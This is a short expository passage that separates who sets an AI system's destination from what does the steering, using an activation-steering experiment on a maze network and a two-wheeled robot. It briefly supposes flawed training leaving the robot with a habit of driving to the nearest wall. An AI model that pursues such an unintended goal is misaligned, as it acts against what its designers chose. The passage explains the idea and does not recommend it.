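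Who or what set the destination and what is doing the steering are therefore best treated as separate questions. When Mini and colleagues changed one activation to send their network to another part of the maze, they chose the destination, but the network still had to find its way around the walls. The two-wheeled robot likewise heads for a target that somebody else chose. If flawed training had instead left it with a habit of driving to the nearest wall, the network would still be working the wheels and keeping the robot upright.
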